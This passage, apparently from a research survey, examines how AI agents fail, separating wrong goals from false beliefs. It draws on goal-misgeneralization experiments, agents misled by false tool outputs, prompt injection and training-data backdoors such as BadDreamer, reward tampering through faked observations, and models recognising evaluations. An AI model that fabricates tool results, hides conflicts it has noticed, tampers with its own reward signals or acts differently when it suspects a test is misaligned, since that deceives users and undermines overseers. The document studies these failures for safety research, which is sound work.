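*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. When the coin is directly in front of the standard agent, the agent still heads for the end of the level, so the paper concludes that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change its behaviour. The standard agent's behaviour is some evidence against a wrong rule, but an agent that failed to register the coin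 would also carry on to the end.

The agents that trained with coins in the last fifth of the level are further evidence against a wrong rule. They had good reason to believe that coins are always near the end, but they still collected coins elsewhere. A false belief about where coins usually are is therefore not enough to cause the failure if the agent goes for coins it sees. A stronger wrong rule could still be responsible, such as a belief that coins in the middle of a level are worth nothing. One could test for that by letting the agent collect a few of those coins and earn the points, but only if it can still learn.

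Researchers have to look inside a network to check what it registers. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does this with another of Langosco's agents, a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training. When it could be anywhere in testing, the mouse sometimes went to the corner instead. Among the 128 channels about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 whose activity showed where the cheese was.

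They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often sent the mouse towards a spot with no cheese.

This agent therefore had information about the moved cheese and could act on it. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent had several goals, and that features of the maze determined which of them it pursued. A wrong reading may still have contributed, because cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even when the walking distance was the same. The network may have detected distant cheese less strongly. The CoinRun agent is also a different agent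 in a different game, so it could still have been unable to detect its coin.

One agent can have more than one of these problems. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earns points for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where it always made sense to collect every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need, which looks like a wrong goal. Occasionally it also spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which looks like a wrong reading, because that display only listed the keys it was already carrying.

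### Whether the CoinRun agent has beliefs at all

The three explanations treat the agent's goals and beliefs as separate. The CoinRun agent is a network that takes in one picture at a time and chooses an action. It has no memory and doesn't predict the next picture, so it has no explicit transition model and no belief state that builds up over time.

The network can still register a platform or fail to register a coin, so a wrong reading is possible. It is harder to say what would distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong rule. Training left the network with a tendency to go right, and there may be no fact about whether it does so to reach the end of the level or to reach a coin it expects to find there.

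One part of the system, the *critic*, does make forecasts, however. It estimates how much reward is still to come, and Langosco and colleagues trained it together with the *actor*, which chooses the actions. They showed the critic 950 pictures from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If the coin has moved, the high estimate at the end is mistaken, so the critic has something close to a wrong rule about where reward comes from.

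The actor's behavior does not match the critic's estimates, though. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic's false estimate may have influenced the actor during training, but it does not explain what the actor did at the wall. The actor also didn't turn back to look for a coin. This is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because an agent without memory could hardly carry out a search.

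### Why behaviour does not settle the question

An agent's choices depend on its beliefs and its values together, so different combinations can lead to the same choice. Suppose an agent can either go to an object on a nearby ledge or run to the end of the level, and consider two sets of beliefs and values:

- The agent values a coin at 10 points and the end of the level at nothing. It thinks there is a 90% chance of a coin at the end and a 10% chance that the object on the ledge is one. Running to the end is worth 9 points to it, and the ledge is worth 1.
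- The agent knows that the object is a coin and that there is none at the end. It values a coin at 1 point and the end of the level at 9. Running to the end is again worth 9 points, and the ledge 1.

Watching this choice a thousand times will not show an observer which description is correct, just as more readings of the draining tank could not separate the gauge's gain from the level. Other choices might help. For instance, if the observer takes away the ledge and offers the agent a coin in its hand, the descriptions predict different behaviour, as long as the agent recognises the coin.

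Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) showed that the problem is worse if the observer doesn't know how the agent reasons. The paper describes an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. The agent's *policy* π specifies what it does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and tries to infer p and R from it.

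They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. An agent that always runs right could therefore want to reach the end of the level and plan well, or want to avoid the end and always choose the worst action by its own standards. It could also want coins, or nothing at all, and run right regardless.

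Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the perfectly bad planner is almost as simple as the good one. The planner that ignores its reward is among the simplest. A realistic account of a person, with their particular biases, is probably much longer. To choose the sensible explanation, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible goal. Observation alone cannot provide these assumptions.

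The theorem is beyond dispute, but the argument about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are long is an informal conjecture. The result also assumes that the observer sees only the agent's behaviour. Engineers can inspect a network's internal activity and training history as well, as Mini and colleagues did. They still have to make an assumption about which internal signals count as beliefs, but they have much more evidence to check it against.

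### Inferring beliefs by assuming the rest

Several methods do recover beliefs from behaviour. Each of them makes the problem solvable by assuming that some of the unknowns are already known.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, look for false beliefs about dynamics, meaning a wrong transition model. They first watch a person do tasks with known goals and assume that the person acts almost optimally according to their own idea of how the controls work. The probability of choosing action a in state s is

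π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₓ exp Q(s, x)

where the sum runs over all the available actions x. Q(s, a) is how good the action seems to the person. It combines the known reward for the next state with the value of what can follow, averaged over the next states that the person's own transition model predicts. The method searches for the transition model that makes the observed actions most likely. It can then use that model to work out what the person wants in a new task.

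A single task is not enough, because if someone is trying to reach one target, a model in which every button leads straight to that target explains whatever they press. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, and sometimes also assume that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often. Using the method, the researchers found that the players' actions made more sense for a slower version of the game than for the real one. They then added an assistant that used each key press to work out where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less.

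The result shows that the inferred model was useful, but not that the players believed it. They may have understood the physics and been too slow to act on it, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may plan with a simplified model even if they know better. The method also assumes that the player sees the state correctly, so it would count a misread screen as a false belief about the controls. In a simulation, a method that inferred goals and dynamics together did much worse than theirs.

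Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, try to recover an agent's transition and observation models, rewards and changing belief state together. They assume that the agent plans rationally and knows the structure of its task but may be wrong about the numbers. Their simulated animal looks for food in two boxes, whose colours give unreliable hints about whether there is food inside. Food appeared in one box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal believed the probability was 0.2. It was also wrong about how reliable the colours were. From the animal's actions and the colours it saw, the method recovered both its false beliefs and how much it disliked walking and opening boxes. The simulated animal reasoned exactly as the method assumes, but real animals may not.

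*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) separates *blind spots*, features of the state that the agent cannot perceive, from *execution noise*, such as slips and carelessness. The method relies on an observer who knows the true state and the best action in it. In one test, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colours apart. After 100 observations, the method assigned 70% probability to the correct blind spot and estimated that the agent mostly acted as if the object were green. The agent was using a default assumption in place of what it couldn't see, so its wrong readings came partly from a wrong rule.

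The method was less accurate at estimating noise, which it put at 40% when the true figure was 10%. In a second test, people cooked dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. The method identified the exact set of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. It did much worse when the researchers fixed the noise at 1%, because it then treated ordinary slips as additional blind spots. The method has no separate category for errors from a wrong world model, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues say these count as noise.

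Methods with different assumptions would explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour differently. Reddy and colleagues' method, given the coin as the goal, would search for a false transition model in which running right leads to the coin. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method would probably report a blind spot for the coin's position. A method that assumed the agent's beliefs were true and inferred its reward would find a reward for reaching the end of the level. All three explanations would fit the behaviour well, so a good fit is not evidence for the explanation a method was built to find.

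### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term "goal misgeneralization" conflates different problems. He imagines two AI systems that both seem to make people happy during training. One cares about happiness but has a distorted concept of it, so once it is powerful enough it locks people in cells and drugs them with opiates. The other never cared about happiness, but had a mixture of other aims that happened to produce kind behaviour in training and stop doing so later.

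Soares worries that people who confuse these problems will dismiss both as a lack of skill. They would argue that a smarter AI would surely understand what people mean by happiness, and that GPT-4 could already explain why the opiates don't count. Soares agrees that it would understand, but says the hard part is making it care. He compares the second system to humans, who invented condoms, but not because they misunderstood genetic fitness. Their ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and were never trying to maximise it.

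In the terms used here, better knowledge can fix a wrong rule or a wrong reading, but not a wrong goal. Soares's distorted concept of happiness is harder to classify. If the AI's goal is to do what people mean by happiness and it has misunderstood them, an explanation should help. If its goal is the distorted concept itself, it can agree that people meant something else and still pursue that goal.

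Most of the replies are about the term. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks that "generalization" only means that an agent learns in some situations and acts in others, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when programmers say their software did the wrong thing. Another commenter objected that "misgeneralization" suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization".

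One of the CoinRun paper's authors replied that the AI with the opiates is not an example of goal misgeneralization. If its designers rewarded it for making people happy and it still scores well on that reward, they specified the wrong reward. The author conceded that the paper's definition has flaws, for example because an agent may care about things outside the environment where the reward is defined.

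Another commenter defended the term by saying it refers to a "behavioral goal", which is whatever goal best predicts what the system does. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well, but only one of them still does after the coin is moved. This use of the term is consistent and avoids difficult questions about what is going on inside the agent. But then calling a failure goal misgeneralization doesn't settle whether the agent needs different goals or better information. None of these replies refutes Soares's point about caring, and one commenter who rejected his distinction between the two systems still called the difference between knowing and caring a "basic fact about goals".

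### What newer experiments support

Work published in 2025 and 2026 has made goal misgeneralization easier to prevent and predict, but most of it was not designed to tell the three explanations apart.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare the informative training levels can be. In their version of the cheese maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner usually reaches the cheese. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1 maze in 100 has the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may never correct it.

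Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most *regret*, the difference between its score and the best possible score on that level. A mouse that ignores the cheese has the most regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets many more of those mazes. They proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its score on any mixture of levels will be within the same margin of the best possible.

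In experiments, ordinary training failed in two of three games until about 10% of levels were informative. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% were. The best of them, which could calculate regret exactly, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. When the methods had to estimate regret from experience, one did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. All these results also depend on the reward being correct in the rare levels.

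The theory treats the failure as a wrong goal, but the experiments fit all three explanations. Extra mazes with the cheese elsewhere could change the mouse's goal, correct a false rule about where cheese is, or teach it to recognize cheese in unfamiliar places. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels could have the same three effects.

Experiments where an agent has to choose between objects give better evidence for wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. Here too, an agent can reach an object by accident. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the study counted reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

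Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between every possible pair of 24 objects. If an agent has stable preferences, it should be possible to score the objects so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one over the other. For example, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Such scores predicted the more popular object in 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back.

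The agents also kept some attraction to features of their first target after training on a second one. We would expect a wrong goal to produce such consistent and lasting preferences, and they are harder to explain by occasional misreadings. But a low score could also mean that an agent tends not to notice an object. Black was the least influential feature. Training on one feature also sometimes changed the agents' attraction to another, which could mean that the network confuses the two.

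*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to supporting the wrong-rule explanation. It studies agents that plan by proposing targets and estimating whether they can reach them. The paper argues that correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, because the agent becomes less likely to choose a bad target. This correction can only work for agents that make such estimates, so the paper provides little evidence about the CoinRun agent.

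*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate a wrong reading from a wrong goal. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. They then trained *probes*, small programs that decode information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct where the model represented itself and the goal. The decoded maps were coarse but roughly right, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. Researchers can therefore judge a move against the model's own map as well as the real grid. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, the model has misread its situation, and we don't need to suppose it has a different goal.

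The same study found behaviour that a misread map does not easily explain. In some grids, the researchers placed a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The prompt defined the symbol for a key, so the model probably identified it correctly. Collecting keys may have been a goal in itself, or the model may have assumed that a key in a maze always opens something, which would be a wrong rule.

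## False readings from sensors and tools

In the coin and cheese games, the agents received accurate pictures, so any misreading arose inside the network. A reading can also be false before it reaches the agent. It may be wrong by chance, out of date, or falsified by an outsider or by the agent itself to raise its own reward. An agent that receives a false reading may be wrong only about the present, or it may also be wrong about how reliable the source is.

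### Chance, delay and forgery

A chance error, such as the undamaged camera's false "open" report, leaves the agent wrong only about the present situation. If the agent also misjudges the sensor's reliability, as with the scratched lens, its world model is wrong too.

A stale report was true when the sensor made it. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a door is open, and any door in the building has a 5% chance of changing position each minute. After t minutes without another look, its belief should be

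0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ

The robot's probability that the door is open is 0.86 after one minute and 0.79 after three, just below the 0.8 it requires before driving on. If it drives after one minute and hits a door that somebody has just shut, it was wrong only about the present. If it assumes that doors never move, its transition model is wrong. If it treats a camera feed that is ten minutes late as live, its observation model is wrong.

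In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues also distinguish stale readings, which arrive late or with the wrong time stamp, from stale beliefs, where the incoming readings are fine but the agent's memory still describes an earlier situation. Agents built on language models are prone to stale beliefs because they usually can't tell how long ago a message arrived. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) argues that they therefore rely too much on old information in some conversations and too little in others.

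Repeated readings average out noise but not forgery. Suppose a robot allows a 5% chance that somebody has replaced its camera's feed with one that always shows an open door. Starting from even odds, its belief that the door is open climbs to about 0.94 after three "open" reports and then falls. A working camera would report an open door as shut one time in ten, so a long run of only "open" reports makes a forged feed more likely. After 20 in a row, the belief is down to 0.77, and the robot should stop. If a robot that reasons this way is still deceived by a forged feed, it may be wrong only about the present situation. A robot whose observation model leaves out forgery has a wrong world model, and it would take the same 20 reports as near-certain proof that the door is open.

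An agent that falsifies its own readings may have no false beliefs. If its reward depends on a camera's image, it can gain from a false image even when it knows what is in front of the camera.

### STT-Arena: plans that go out of date

Language-model agents use software tools to look things up and to act, and the situation can change between tool calls. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such changes with 227 tasks, each set in a small simulated world. When a preset condition is met, the program changes that world, and the agent has to discover the change by using its tools or asking a simulated user.

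In one task, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours. An agent that checks the hours again can reassign the shipment so that it still arrives in time. Of the 227 tasks, 71 are easy, 67 medium and 59 hard. The other 30 are impossible after the change, and the agent should tell the user so.

Claude-4.6-Opus completed 35.39% of the tasks, the most of the 20 general-purpose models the researchers tested. It succeeded on 42% of the easy tasks, 24% of the hard ones and 52% of the impossible ones. When the researchers removed the mid-task changes, all four models they compared scored higher, so general trouble with tools does not explain the whole result. Newer models have since replaced these, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the exact scores.

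Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and described three recurring patterns, but did not count how often each occurs. In the first, *stale-state execution*, the agent keeps to a plan it made before the change, for example by repeatedly retrying a blocked route. Until a call fails, the agent may just have an outdated belief that it has no reason to doubt. After several failures, it has evidence that something has changed, and it may instead be following a false rule, such as that failed calls usually work on a retry, or reading the replies carelessly.

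In another pattern, the agent notices a failure but mistakes its cause. For example, it may treat a regulatory restriction as a technical fault, or a missing record as a temporary glitch. An error message is a reading, and the agent needs a correct observation model to work out which situation produced it. If the message is ambiguous, even a good model cannot identify a single cause. In the remaining pattern, the agent adapts its plan but stops once an intermediate step succeeds, without checking whether the whole task is done.

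The researchers then had a language model edit example runs so that the agent diagnosed failures, rechecked the situation and verified the result. A small model trained on the edited runs scored 25.11% and used 15.3 tool calls per task, compared with 23.10% and 32.7 calls for one trained on the originals. Nearly all of the net gain in score came from the 30 impossible tasks, so the model seems mainly to have learned from the edits to recognise when it could not succeed.

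How clearly a tool reports failure also matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply flagged the failure. Agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly, which suggests that the others had misread the situation rather than tried to deceive. Even so, an agent should not state a value as fact when it doesn't have one.

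### False facts and hostile instructions

A tool can also work normally and return false information, which changes what the agent believes about the situation but not its task. In *prompt injection*, by contrast, an outsider tries to replace the task by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read.

Defences against malicious instructions in a tool's output may not help against false data. An agent can be suspicious of any instruction it finds there, although *RAISED* (2026) points out that some are legitimate, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. A false price looks like a true one, so the agent has to judge whether the source is reliable or check the price against other information.

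In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. In the search test, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, for example by naming the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current chancellor. The table shows how often the models passed on such plausible falsehoods.

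| Tool | All items | Items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also repeated the false answer about half the time.

Trusting a tool over one's own answer is often reasonable. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on its own, a calculator is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds are 11 to 1 that it is the calculator. If the model accepts the calculator's answer and is wrong, it has made a state error, but its belief about the calculator's reliability may still be correct.

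This defence doesn't cover all of the results. The models repeated a false search answer in 12.6% of runs even when it was the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. When two Qwen models passed on a false calculation, their reasoning text mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and gave the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers containing a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. Leaving out a conflict the model had noticed is bad conduct whichever value it believed, and better information about the tool would not necessarily correct it.

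### What makes agents accept a false fact

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that models trust a result more because it comes from a tool. Six models adopted false calculations in 40.2% of cases when the calculation tool returned them, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool. For web searches, the source made little difference.

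Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Claude Opus 5 on an artificial task in which it had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis. The model adopted a false code from a tool record in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test, but never from a statement in its own earlier messages. However, the tool format was not necessary to mislead the model. When Bronder announced two records in advance and put both in the same message, plain text misled it in all 60 trials and the tool result in 57 of 60.

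Marking the tool record as "unchecked" did not help either: the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model an independent tool for checking codes. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code. That run also used different instructions, which invited the model to check, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

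Agents can also do badly when true information is available. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four invented worlds with 15,476 articles, so that models could not answer from memory. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search without limit and several articles supported the truth. It rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and the models remained highly confident when wrong. The agents had access to the evidence they needed to correct a state error, but they may have held a false rule that the top result is usually right, or just failed to compare the sources.

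False information can also be worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's prompt and tools the same and changed only what the tools returned. On questions that require facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with true pages, 22.3 with no information and 4.7 with misleading pages that were consistently off the point. It scored 39.1 when only the early information was misleading and later searches returned true pages. GPT-4o, an older but stronger model, fell from 52.7 with no information to 2.8 with misleading pages.

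*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small share of false material caused much of the rise in errors. Five older models normally gave wrong verdicts on 7.9% of claims. The figure rose to 40.2% when one in ten retrieved passages was false and 55.8% when three in ten were, but only to 57.9% at five in ten. Neutral, news-like wording misled the models more often than formal text full of citations.

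Tools also mislead agents when no one has planted errors. *ToolGate* (2026) examined an agent that uses tools to analyse images. In 309 cases, the agent's own judgement was correct and the tool's output was wrong. In 43 of these, the output changed the agent's answer to a wrong one. These figures are rough, because a model labelled the calls and two labelling runs disagreed on about a third of them.

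### Run-time deception and poisoned training data

All these experiments deceive an agent while it is working. In *data poisoning*, an outsider instead corrupts the data from which an agent learns its world model. Wang and colleagues trace both kinds of attack through six stages of a system that plans with a learned world model. Their stages correspond roughly to world-model errors and state errors, though they do not sort faults this way themselves.

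| Stage | What it covers | Likely result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data and observations | Training data and live sensor readings | Either error |
| 2. State and memory | Estimate of the present situation | State error |
| 3. Dynamics and imagination | Predicted results of actions | World-model error |
| 4. Evaluation and planning | Goals, costs and choice of plan | Wrong goal or bad choice |
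| 5. Action and control | Carrying out the plan | Bad execution |
| 6. Feedback and update | Records of outcomes, and learning from them | Either error becomes lasting |

The match is not exact. For example, if a network's training has left it unable to detect a type of hazard, the fault appears at the second stage, but the agent will misread every situation that contains that hazard.

The first stage includes both poisoning and run-time deception, so knowing where an attack enters isn't enough to tell which error it causes. Wang and colleagues describe a poisoning attack called BadDreamer, which adds a rider to the start of training videos but leaves the original continuation, without the rider. The video model learns to leave visible riders out of its predictions. In a run-time attack, researchers placed objects near a parked vehicle, which distorted a laser sensor's record of the vehicle's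 past movement and so changed the forecast of where it would go. Removing the objects makes new readings accurate again, whereas the poisoned model will keep making its mistake until somebody retrains or replaces it.

The right repair therefore depends on which part of the system has kept the corruption. Attackers can combine the two methods by altering a world model in advance so that it misbehaves only when a particular object comes into view. Removing the object stops the misbehavior but leaves the altered model in place. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the world model never changed. It received false pictures while a separate policy was learning from its predictions. The policy retained the bad behavior it had learned, so checking the world model for alterations would not have revealed the problem.

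Deceiving an agent at run time can also poison its model if the agent learns from experience. A false reading enters its records, an update builds it into the model, and the error carries over to later situations. Wang and colleagues say the attacks they reviewed demonstrate parts of this process but not all of it. An agent's notes can also preserve an error, as with the software service that the agent wrote off. Bronder adds that a saved guess can later be mistaken for something the agent looked up, because it is retrieved with a record number and a time stamp.

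An outsider can give an agent a false world model without touching its training data, by choosing the evidence it sees. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study tools that behave well while an agent tries them out and do harm only later, when a hidden condition holds. The agent may be right about every reply it has seen but wrong to expect the same behaviour in future, which is a world-model error. Yan and colleagues trained a detector on both the trial calls and the proposed final action. The best version let through 4.2% of harmful actions and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, its combined score fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100.

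### Rocks, diamonds and fake pictures

In the remaining case, the agent itself makes the reading false. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The software that calculates its reward works as designed but receives a false input.

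The main example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area. In the version with tampering, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a special square, a fake diamond is added to its view. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A fifth visit removes all the fakes.

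The agent gets the most reward by visiting the special square four times and then walking to the goal area. If the goal area fills its view and there is only one real diamond, delivering that diamond earns 1 point per step, while four fakes earn 4.

Everitt and colleagues explain the incentive with a chain of causes. What the camera shows depends on the state and on how the camera relates to the state:

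observation = O(state, θ)

Here θ stands for that relationship, including any pictures on the lens. The designers assume that θ will stay within a normal range, but the agent can change θ, which changes the observation and raises the reward without moving a diamond. The agent can tamper in this way to get more reward, without wanting to deceive anyone.

The agent may have no false beliefs here. It can know where the real diamond is and that the others are fake, and it needs a good world model to discover that the trick works. The fakes also block the agent's own view, which discourages it from using the trick, but this disadvantage disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate cameras.

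### Rewards based on history or belief

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's entire history of observations and actions instead of its latest observation. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it acts that way. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves right and then stops. A detour to the special square would appear in the history and receive no reward. But a designer who already knew the right moves could program them directly, so Everitt and colleagues consider this remedy mostly impractical. A useful reward function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it.

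The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to calculate the reward from the agent's belief state. In the grid it works as follows:

1. The agent first sees the grid without fakes, and its belief state records where the real diamond is.
2. It visits the special square, and a diamond appears in its view of an empty square. The agent knows about the fakes, so it would expect this picture whether or not the square held a real diamond. The factor O in the belief update is the same in both cases, and the belief does not change.
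3. The reward function finds no additional diamond in the belief state and pays nothing. The agent can earn more only by moving the real one.

A trained agent will not necessarily keep such a record. But the view in this grid can clear again, so an agent that has learned to predict its future observations needs to remember what is behind the fakes.

The agent might now gain by altering its beliefs instead of its camera. Suppose the belief state lists two probabilities, and the reward function gives a reward when the first is high. If the agent's model changed to list them in the opposite order, the same belief would produce a different reward. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if it will use its current model to choose all its later actions, and uses that model to judge every outcome. This agent has nothing to gain from changing its future model. Their argument assumes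 that the reward function stays fixed and that nothing outside the agent responds directly to its model or beliefs.

### What belief-based rewards assume

According to Everitt and colleagues, the method works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly and the belief state tracks progress on the task. Whether the belief state tracks progress depends on the agent's world model.

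First, suppose the agent doesn't know about the fakes and believes that its view of any square is right 99% of the time. It starts out 2% sure that an empty square in the goal area holds a diamond. When a fake appears there, its belief rises to 0.67, and a belief-based reward gives it credit for most of a diamond that doesn't exist. The agent would not have planned this, because it expected nothing from the special square. But after a few accidental visits, it may conclude that the square creates diamonds and keep going back. It would then act like an agent that tampers on purpose, while believing that it was doing its job. The method removes the incentive to fake success knowingly, but it doesn't protect against a world-model error about the camera.

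Second, suppose the fakes never clear and the agent cannot test a diamond by pushing it. "The square makes diamonds" and "the square makes pictures" then predict the same future observations, so, as with the gauge on the tank, looking more will not show which is true. The agent's early views showed where the real diamond was, but if it has learned only to predict what it will see, it has no reason to remember. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the history makes it clear that the task is complete, which gives it a reason to seek revealing observations. This helps if the agent is unsure, but not if it is confidently wrong.

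Everitt and colleagues did not test any of this on trained agents. The experiments with false tool outputs offer some evidence, though mixed, on whether current language models would meet the condition. If a reward function took a model's answers as its beliefs, false search results would often distort the reward. But Yang and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of three models just after the calculation tool replied. The probes distinguished true replies from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models often passed the false ones on. A reward based on internal activity might therefore be less vulnerable to false tool outputs than one based on answers. However, the researchers could label the false replies for the probes because they had made them, and a designer guarding against unknown faults would not have those labels.

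## Beliefs about whether a situation is a test

The researchers who gave agents false tool replies usually invented the surrounding tasks too, and a language model can sometimes work out that the setting is invented. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition, or belief, that it is being tested. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

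Whether a situation is a test is part of the state because it affects what happens next. Deleting a company's records destroys evidence if the company exists, but harms nobody if researchers made the company up. A false belief about whether a situation is a test is therefore a state error. But a model rarely gets direct proof either way, so its belief depends heavily on its estimate of how common tests are, which is part of its world model.

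### How the base rate changes the answer

The belief update is easiest to follow here in odds:

odds of "real" after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in a real situation than in a test. Suppose a model finds untidy files, typing errors and years of dull email, which together have a likelihood ratio of 20. If one episode in ten is real, the odds that the situation is real start at 1 to 9 and rise to 20 to 9, so the model should be 69% sure that it is real. If only one episode in a hundred is real, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 20 to 99, so the model should be 17% sure.

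Now suppose that one in ten episodes is real, but the model has learned that only one in a hundred is, perhaps because it spent most of its training in artificial exercises. It weighs the files and emails correctly and still concludes that it is probably in a test. Of every 100 episodes with this evidence, about 69 are real, and the model mistakes all of them for tests. The other 31 are tests, so its conclusion happens to be true.

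Evaluators can make tests more realistic, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If a test copied a real situation exactly, the ratio would be 1, and the model's belief would stay at its base rate however carefully the model examined the situation.

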